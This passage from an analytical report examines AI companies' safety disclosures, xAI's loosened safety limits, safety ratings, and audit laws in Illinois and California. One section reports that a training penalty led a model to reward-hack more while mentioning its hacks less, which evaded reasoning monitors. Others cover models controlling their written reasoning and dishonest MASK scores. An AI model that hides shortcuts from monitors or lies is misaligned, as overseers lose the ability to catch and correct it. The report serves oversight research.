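A vendor could improve its results on the first three tests by training a larger model, and present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not the vendor means to mislead. On the tests in the last two rows, more capable models tend to score worse. OpenAI therefore had little reason to expect flattery to disappear as its models improved, but it had no launch test for flattery in April 2025.

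In one of the paper's examples, Google DeepMind had reported results on the questions in a bias test called BBQ for which the text makes the right answer clear. BBQ includes these questions as a reading check, for comparison with the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous questions.

The problem can lie in how a company calculates a score. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and lower scores are better. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one model always gives its confidence as 60% and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 99% and is right 90% of the time. The first model's confidence matches its accuracy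 exactly, yet it scores 0.24. The second is overconfident but scores 0.10 because it is right more often. Across the chat models, the correlation between Brier scores and accuracy was 95.5%.

A high correlation makes a test score poor evidence of additional safety work. The test can still be useful, since users benefit if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions. A company can provide better evidence by testing the same model with and without a particular safety technique. A low correlation proves little by itself, because a badly designed test can also have one.

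The figures come from models available in 2024, many of them small, and the correlations may differ for current models. But it is still unsafe to assume that making a model more capable also makes it safer. The reinforcement learning that improves a model's reasoning also makes it more prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut its developers did not want.

### Google's accidental penalty

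A safety measure can improve while the behavior it is meant to track gets worse. In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on its new model, and the full report gave the details. Google estimated the effect of such a penalty by analyzing a small training run that was not part of any production model.

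Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the word frequency would have thought the model was behaving better.

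If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks could have caught at most 89% of them at the start of training and at most 64% at the end. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

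The finding matters beyond Google because OpenAI now relies on monitoring models' written reasoning to catch dangerous behavior during tests. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that such monitoring may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Google cites its result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

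The disclosure is good evidence that a company will sometimes publish an unflattering result. Google admitted a mistake, measured its effect and gave rivals information that could help them avoid it. But Google risked fairly little by admitting it, because the measurements came from a small run and the details appeared deep in a long technical report. The disclosure is weak evidence of whether Google would be as open about a fault that could stop a launch.

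Some gaps in safety reports exist because nobody has yet built the right test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, an ability that could help a model hide its intentions. Google could not have reported a score for this ability in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

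### Other reasons for not publishing

Companies may leave information out because of commercial bias or for security reasons. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be useful to a terrorist. But security does not explain why Google took five months to name its outside testers, or why companies publish so little on chatbot addiction.

Companies may also keep research confidential. Strauss and colleagues describe a drop in published research between 2023 and 2024 that was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They think the company may be holding back work for competitive reasons, but note that it had changed from a pure research lab into the home of the Gemini products. Fear of lawsuits is another reason for secrecy, since records of how people use a product could reveal bias or manipulation. A company could therefore study a harm thoroughly and publish nothing,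 and anyone counting its papers would wrongly conclude that it had ignored the subject.

Researchers' beliefs also influence which topics they choose. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the focus on alignment to a concern with existential risk, which spread from the companies to some universities. They regard this concern as a distraction from present harms. Someone who believes a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe would reasonably put alignment first, even with no product to sell.

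Access to data may explain why universities also publish little about AI in everyday use. Only the companies have full records of conversations, failures and internal tests, while outsiders depend on press reports and old or limited collections of chats. Some questions about training are also hard to answer from outside. For example, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared the effects of different training stages and found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seemed to come from its initial training and from fine-tuning on example answers, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers, who cautioned that it may not hold for other companies' models.

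Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders different levels of access to records of how AI systems behave in use. Verified academics would receive limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel companies to hand over the rest. Companies that took part would get some protection from lawsuits.

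## xAI's Grok, safety ratings and what customers choose

Until outsiders get that kind of access, customers have to judge a vendor by what it publishes and by its public failures. If enough customers avoided vendors with bad safety records, reputation could make safety work profitable without any law or lawsuit. Grok's maker, xAI, is a good test of this idea because its safety record is poor and unusually public.

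### Missed dates and a late card

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI signed the same voluntary commitments as Google. On February 10, 2025, it published a first safety framework, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and the company promised an updated version within three months. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported in May that xAI had missed that deadline. The full version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated August 20, more than three months after the deadline.

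On July 9, xAI released Grok 4. A week later, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company had published no system card and would not say whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless".

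The day before xAI launched Grok 4, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized for the "horrific behavior" but did not mention the episode during its hour-long launch event, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The company soon found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what xAI or its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. xAI changed the model's standing instructions and published them, though few of its critics could have demanded this under any rule.

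xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, six weeks after the release. It contains information that mattered to the public. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 answered at least 60% of the questions in a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists average 22%. xAI wrote that it had put filters on biological and chemical weapons topics, and that the model refused nearly all clearly criminal requests.

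Those refusals depended heavily on a policy in the model's standing instructions. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI apparently added instructions against misuse only in late August. If so, the card describes a safer product than the one people had been using since July.

xAI could probably have published the card sooner. It had already named several of the card's tests in its February draft, including public ones on virology, hacking and lying, and the card is only seven pages long. xAI has since produced cards more regularly. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes testing "largely similar" to Grok 4's, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation.

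### A limit that lasted six days

The February draft contained example limits for several tests, and safeguards would count as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within them. By August most of the limits were gone.

| Test | Example limit in the February draft | Grok 4's score | Limit in the August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 15% | 60% | None |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 47% | None |
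| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% | None |
| Hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% | None |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% | None |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | Under 50% | 43% | Under 50% |

The comparison is rough because the February figures were placeholders and xAI measured the first five scores with safeguards removed. A version that refused the questions might have stayed within the limits. In August, xAI also added a limit requiring models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Still, the only draft limit xAI kept was the one Grok 4 met. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, noticed the same thing about the hacking tests.

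xAI softened its plans for emergencies as well. In February it wrote that it would immediately notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In August it wrote that it "may" do so if it decides that this is warranted.

xAI's remaining limit was loose enough that the company could release a model that lied 49% of the time on MASK. The test checks whether a model's answers in situations where lying would be useful conflict with its answers when asked separately what it believes.

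Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a new coding model. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. xAI justified this by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework contained no such exception, and Gallagher argues that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. Grok 4.1's reasoning version later scored 49%.

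This fits the definition of cutting corners better than Google's late model card or OpenAI's week of tests. xAI's promise was specific and unconditional, and it released the model despite a score well over the limit. If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test for a coding model, it could have said so in the framework it had finished less than a week before. Its motive is unclear, since its justification doesn't show whether it was trying to save time or keep up with rivals.

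Outsiders could tell that xAI had broken its limit because the limit was a number. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which make it much harder to see when a company has crossed them. A company that makes a precise promise may therefore damage its reputation by taking a risk that would not damage the reputation of a company with a vague promise.

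xAI seems to have responded more to California's SB 53 than to its own deadline. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated December 30, two days before the law took effect, and states near the beginning that it complies with the law. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. If the law had been in force in August, xAI could have faced a fine over the coding model, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

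### The people in the pictures

In May 2025 Dataconomy mentioned that Grok would undress women in photos when asked. This became an international scandal in early 2026, as people used Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including children. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticized xAI over reports of "mass generation of CSAM" (child sexual abuse material).

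xAI had promised something relevant. Its card for Grok 4 listed filters that reject requests for child abuse material, so either the filters did not cover the image tools or they failed. Its August framework was less help, because it concentrated on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Fake nude pictures would not reach that level however many Grok made.

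This failure is hard to call unforeseeable, because the press had described the problem months earlier. Whether xAI knowingly cut a corner or was merely careless depends on whether anyone there had proposed a fix and been refused.

The case gives reason to doubt that customers will discipline a careless vendor. The people in the pictures were harmed, while the users who made the pictures got what they asked for and had a reason to stay, like drivers at a lenient testing station. Regulators also acted, so any tightening of xAI's rules cannot be attributed to bad publicity alone.

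xAI appears to believe that many customers want fewer restrictions. In the card for a later model, Grok 4.5, xAI (which now trades as SpaceXAI) wrote that it does not restrict "any legitimate use case" and that the card's main purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. There is a fair argument for this, since filters do block biologists and security researchers with good reasons for their questions. But a document that other companies use to report risks has become, at least in its stated purpose, a guide to what the product does well.

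### How experts grade the companies

Few customers will read a framework and compare it with a later model card, but a rating could do this for them. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year and wants it to create "reputational pressure" on companies whose incentives may favor profit over safety.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and how the company handles serious incidents, and grouped the indicators into six areas. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get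 an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and anything below 0.7 is an F.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D− | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | C− | D− | F | Yes |
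| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | C− | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" means a company's preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, including its plans for keeping such systems under control.

xAI had been fourth, with a D and a score of 1.17, in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The image scandal is only one possible reason for the fall. The institute also added two indicators on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. A company could drop in the ratings without doing any less safety work than before.

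The four companies that did not answer the survey also have the four lowest scores. Perhaps companies with little to show prefer not to answer. But not answering also leaves the graders with less evidence, and the institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot check companies' claims independently, and it does not grade how well they protect their models' weights, because they rarely publish that information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see non-public material for much the same reason.

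Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises a different objection. The institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, and several of its graders share that concern. Dropping the existential safety grades and averaging the other five areas leaves the companies in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart, change places. The graders' views could still have influenced those five areas, but the ranking barely depends on the existential safety grades, where those views matter most.

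Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable point about ordinary business use, but it is less convincing for dangerous uses, because a criminal who downloads the model can leave the controls out.

Part of the current harms grade comes from standard safety tests, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on some tests of this kind rise with a model's general ability. A company with a weaker model might therefore get a lower grade for reasons unrelated to its safety work.

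### Grading the promises alone

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, takes a narrower approach. It has rated AI companies since 2024, when *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported its first results. In Stelling et al. (2025), its researchers scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. xAI got 16%, slightly below the median of 18%.

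Anthropic's score is out of date because it is based on a policy the company replaced in February 2026. The scores also measure only what companies have written down. xAI and Anthropic both received 21% for analyzing and evaluating risks, the part that includes thresholds, although xAI had exceeded one of its own thresholds within a week. xAI scored lowest on measures to reduce risks, with 5%.

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. So a large part of the shortfall, at least on paper, doesn't come from not knowing how to do better.

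The two ratings agree on the top two companies but not on everything below them. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Google's framework uses more discretionary language, whereas broader ratings also credit its research and model cards. The two ratings don't give buyers a single answer, but ratings based on direct tests may help. One such rating, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates what it would cost an attacker to get around each model's safeguards.

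The ratings support both selection and pressure as explanations. Companies in the same race differ a great deal, which pressure alone does not easily explain. But the institute's graders also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which started from different levels of care, had all weakened earlier pledges to pause, and some cited what competitors might do.

### What buyers did with the information

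Microsoft ran its own safety tests on Grok 4, so it knew more about the model than an ordinary customer could. Despite the results, it offered the model to businesses through its Azure cloud service. On its *Grok 4* product page, Microsoft warns that the model is "less aligned" than the others it tested and sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests.

This is close to the remedy implied by the lemons theory, since a better-informed party tested the product and put the result where buyers would see it. It also shows that a product can stay on sale despite a bad result. Microsoft had a reason to soften the warning, because it earns money when customers use Grok, and a reason to make it harsher, because it is a major investor in OpenAI. Some buyers may have read the warning and sensibly decided that the model was safe enough for tasks such as sorting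 invoices.

Consumers can respond faster. In early 2026 some ChatGPT users moved to Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The dispute was in the headlines, many people have strong opinions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and changing chatbots takes a few minutes. Those are nearly ideal conditions for a company's reputation to affect which chatbot people choose. But users were reacting to a public stand on military use of AI, and they learned nothing from it about how thoroughly either company tests its models.

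Because customers can switch easily, vendors can also lose them by being cautious. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, some users promised to leave for Anthropic. Government buyers may also prefer fewer limits. Anthropic lost a contract over its refusal, while xAI has offered to supply the military "without ideological constraints", as the Future of Life Institute notes.

Business customers often put price first. House committees reported in November 2026 that US companies were adopting cheap Chinese open-weight models despite security warnings. The three Chinese companies in the index scored between 0.47 and 0.88, so these buyers did not choose the vendors with the best safety grades.

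They may still have cared about safety. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep its data there and add its own filters, as Mistral argues. It may care about those protections but very little about whether the developer has a plan for superintelligence. But the protections mostly serve the company and its customers, not the strangers someone else might harm with the same model.

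Large buyers could ask for more than a grade, since a bank that spends millions of dollars a year on AI can insist on terms that someone with a $20 subscription cannot. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the index does not certify how a model will behave in a particular job, and advises purchasing teams to request current test results, independent tests where they exist, incident response plans, and explanations when a vendor changes its safety commitments.

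Ratings may influence companies even if they don't affect customers' choices. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half of the companies now answer it, compared with almost none at first. Tegmark is describing his own project's success, but Stelling and colleagues cite research for a similar point, that companies often respond to public evaluation when it affects recruiting or their relations with regulators. This fits Amodei's account of recruits who cared about Anthropic's safety practices. xAI's failure to return the survey suggests that such pressure has less effect on a company with a poor reputation for safety, because it has little left to protect.

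### When reputation pays for safety work

For reputation to reward careful vendors, customers must be able to see the conduct, care about it, and have an easy way to leave. A simple calculation shows why all three matter. Suppose a vendor earns a profit of $1 billion a year and is considering whether to skip $40 million of testing. Let *v* be the chance that customers find out, *c* the share who would want to leave over it, and *e* the share of those who can leave easily. The vendor's expected loss from skipping the test is then

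$1 billion × *v* × *c* × *e*.

The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Customers find out (*v*) | Want to leave (*c*) | Can leave easily (*e*) | Expected loss | Does the testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms its own users and the press notices | 50% | 20% | 90% | $90 million | Yes |
| The vendor quietly skips a test for a rare disaster | 5% | 60% | 50% | $15 million | No |
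| Businesses have built their software around the model | 50% | 50% | 10% | $25 million | No |
| The victims are strangers | 90% | 3% | 90% | $24 million | No |

Because the three numbers are multiplied together, one low number can remove most of the incentive. In the second row, customers care a great deal but almost never find out. If an audit or a reliable rating raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 14%, the expected loss would be $42 million and the testing would pay for itself. Where businesses are locked in, even certain discovery would raise the loss only to $50 million, and a modest drop in the number of customers who care would cancel the effect. Common technical standards that make it cheaper to change models would help more.

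Better information has the least effect in the last row, which resembles the image scandal. Even if every customer found out, the vendor would expect to lose only $27 million, because so few would leave over harm to someone else.

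## Illinois's audit law and the problem of who pays the auditor

An auditor can read what a company keeps private, so customers could learn far more about hidden safety work from a good audit than from a model card or a rating. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audits in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. But under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

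### What Illinois requires

SB 315 is now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its audit rule applies to any company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Timing | Every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later |
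| Auditor | The developer chooses. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Payment | The developer may pay, but the fee may not depend on the result |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist on review at its offices and restrict notes and copies |
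| Report | Whether the developer "substantially complied", any material departures and the reasons for them, the state of its internal controls, and the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue |

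The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit start a year later.

The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which are to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. An audit like this would probably have caught xAI breaking its own limit on dishonesty. It would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no minimum level of safety, so a company with a weak framework can pass the audit by following it.

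Many of the failures in earlier cases also fall outside the audit because the act covers only catastrophic risks. It uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53, California's law on frontier models. An auditor would have had no duty to check whether OpenAI tested for flattery or how ChatGPT talked to suicidal teenagers.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the audit rule applies. In the earlier liability example, skipping a month of tests would save $40 million, or 40 times that fine. A published report of a serious violation might cost a company more than the fine, by alarming customers or helping plaintiffs. The act contains no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

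OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a related California bill. Their support is consistent with the race models, in which companies benefit from a rule that also binds their rivals. It also committed them to fairly little new work, since both already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators.

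### What other governments chose

California considered mandatory audits first. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the legislature removed that requirement. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom instead signed two laws about AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

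The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. An earlier draft would have created a seven-member commission to set safety standards for AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, from health care to finance. The final law has no commission and requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

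SB 813 also connects audits to liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a passed audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is a sensible compromise, because if a certificate fully protected companies from lawsuits, they would have even more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register. Auditors may not assess systems they helped build, or assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the audited work at the company within the past 12 months. They must state what they could not examine. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

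Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids individual auditors to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company can therefore give it a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a commission to examine whether a system of independent verification organizations would be feasible. Under *Chapter 426*, the commission is to consider licensing these organizations if it recommends such a system, and to report by November 1, 2026. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had opposed HB 797 as a "broad, mandatory" verification regime that would add complexity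 without clear evidence of benefit. The enacted version doesn't require anyone to undergo verification.

The EU's Code of Practice concentrates on the model rather than the company's compliance. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators might find a dangerous ability that the company's tests missed, while an auditor in Illinois might find that the company never ran a test it had promised. The two main exceptions to outside evaluation are for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions, and for a company that searched early for qualified evaluators but could not find any. In the second case, the company must take the missing evidence into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

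Illinois requires audits but does little to regulate auditors, while California regulates auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to be audited twice a year by a federally licensed organization, and would let the government suspend or revoke the license of an auditor that broke the rules.

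### What different audits can establish

Two auditors could both report that a company had followed its framework, even if one spent two weeks reading documents and the other spent a year repeating the company's tests. To help readers tell such audits apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude |
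|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months. Several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, plus some private documents | Whether that system appears to behave as claimed. The auditor can find mistakes but depends heavily on what the company provides |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. Some access to model internals, test logs, computing records, records of safety decisions, and staff in several departments | Whether the company ran a sample of its tests as described, and whether its wider practices match its claims. Fraud could still go unnoticed |
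| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to model internals, more continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything of concern | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks well, with a much better chance of finding subtle errors or deliberate deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, with a full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and management | That the company is not hiding anything significant, with enough confidence to support an international treaty |

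In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best current practice had achieved. They recommended it for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, where the auditor must rule out deception and so must know about every important model and training run, including those the company never mentions. A secret training run would use a lot of computing power, so it might leave a gap in the company's records, but the auditor needs a reliable way to check those records against what the chips did. The auditor also needs deep access to the company's most valuable secrets without giving thieves a new way to reach them. AAL-3 requires much of the same access, as well as a lead auditor who stays for years and can call on many specialist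 subcontractors. Few organizations could supply such a team. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research and trials to make both levels practical.

Even a thorough audit can mislead if it finds that a company's best-known product is well protected but doesn't examine a riskier model that only the company's researchers use. An audit confined to ChatGPT would have missed the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Small changes to a product, such as loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool, can also make an audit out of date within days.

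The Illinois act requires no particular assurance level. Its access rule is broad enough to allow something close to AAL-2, but the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and there are few such standards for AI. Until there are more, auditors will have considerable room to do a quick job. An annual audit could also be slow to reveal problems, and might have found xAI's broken limit almost a year late. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or incident.

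Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or assess products and could gain work if more companies needed audits. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but its assurance levels also make it harder for an auditor to present a superficial check as a thorough one.

### When a certificate is worth paying for

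The earlier lemons example can show how good an audit must be to help careful sellers. In that example, a careful product is worth 100 and costs 70 to make, while a careless one is worth 50 and costs 30. If half the sellers are careful, every product sells for 75, their average value, so careful sellers earn 5 on each sale and careless sellers earn 45.

Now suppose that an auditor checks every seller. All the careful sellers pass, but so do half the careless ones. Out of 100 sellers, 50 careful and 25 careless ones now have certificates, so a certified product is worth on average

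(50 × 100 + 25 × 50) / 75 ≈ 83.

A careful seller can therefore pay up to about 13 per sale for the audit without losing money. But it earned 5 per sale without an audit, so the audit leaves it better off only if it costs less than about 8 per sale.

In the table, careless sellers that fail the audit sell their products for 50.

| Careless sellers that pass | Value of a certified product | Careful seller's profit before the audit fee | Careless seller's average profit before the audit fee |
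|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 in 9 | 95 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 in 4 | 90 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 in 2 | 83 | 13 | 37 |
| All | 75 | 5 | 45 |

In this example, an audit that catches half the careless sellers can keep careful ones in business, but carelessness is still almost three times as profitable. Care becomes more profitable only if the auditor catches more than eight in nine careless sellers. The exact fraction depends on the invented prices and the share of careful sellers, but the example illustrates why a moderately accurate audit may not change how companies behave.

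If every careless seller passes the audit, the certificate adds nothing to the price but still costs money. With a fee of 8 per sale, careful sellers would lose 3 on each sale and leave the market, while careless sellers would still earn 37. A bad audit can therefore make adverse selection worse than it would be with no audit.

### Auditors can cut corners too

Buyers who cannot judge an AI company's safety work usually cannot judge the quality of an audit either. An auditor can save money by interviewing fewer people, accepting the company's own test results or asking no follow-up questions, and the published report may look much the same.

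A careless seller would pay extra for a lenient audit. In the table row where half of careless products pass, a certificate raises the price of a careless product from 50 to 83. Illinois forbids a developer to make the fee depend on the result, but the developer can hire a different auditor the following year. If an audit costs $3 million a year and clients usually stay for ten years, an auditor that loses a new client over a harsh first report gives up $27 million in future fees. The auditor therefore has a reason to be lenient even without a corrupt agreement. Private car-testing stations had the same problem.

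The best evidence that changing who pays can help comes from factories in India. In Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the existing system and made several changes for the others:

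- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent teams measured some of the same pollutants again soon after the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard.

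Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the central fund paid them. Their honesty evidently depended on their incentives, which supports the pressure explanation. The experiment doesn't rule out selection, since a market that rewards leniency could also drive out strict auditors over time.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most. The effect is moderate, but it shows that honest audits can improve companies' conduct as well as the reports about them.

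The Indian figures can also be used to estimate roughly what a captive auditor's certificate is worth. If 59% of plants broke the particulate limit and auditors reported at most 7%, about 88% of violators passed. At that pass rate, a certified product in the lemons example is worth less than 77, compared with 75 with no audit. If reform cut the pass rate by 80%, to about 18%, the value would rise to between 92 and 93. Careless sellers would still earn more than careful ones, about 27 against 22 before fees, so even a large improvement in auditing might need to be backed by fines or liability.

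In Gujarat, an inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney again and compare the number with a legal limit, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a frontier AI company manages catastrophic risk well. A second team can still repeat some AI tests, compare logs with published results and check whether a promised evaluation took place. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder in AI, with perhaps ten developers and a handful of qualified auditors, because each auditor would soon have worked for most of the industry. The Gujarat experiment also cannot show how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements, since the researchers introduced the changes together.

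### The allegations against Delve

Technology companies already buy certificates to reassure customers about data security and privacy, and a dispute over these certificates raises similar questions. Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies collect the evidence for them. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, who claimed to work for a former client, accused Delve of fabricating evidence, writing auditors' conclusions in advance and using audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. TechCrunch's *Delve accused of misleading customers with 'fake compliance'* (2026) reports the writer's allegation that hundreds of customers wrongly believed they had met the rules.

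Delve called the accusations misleading. It said that independent, licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network. It said the supposedly fabricated evidence was templates to help companies document their procedures, similar to those its competitors provide.

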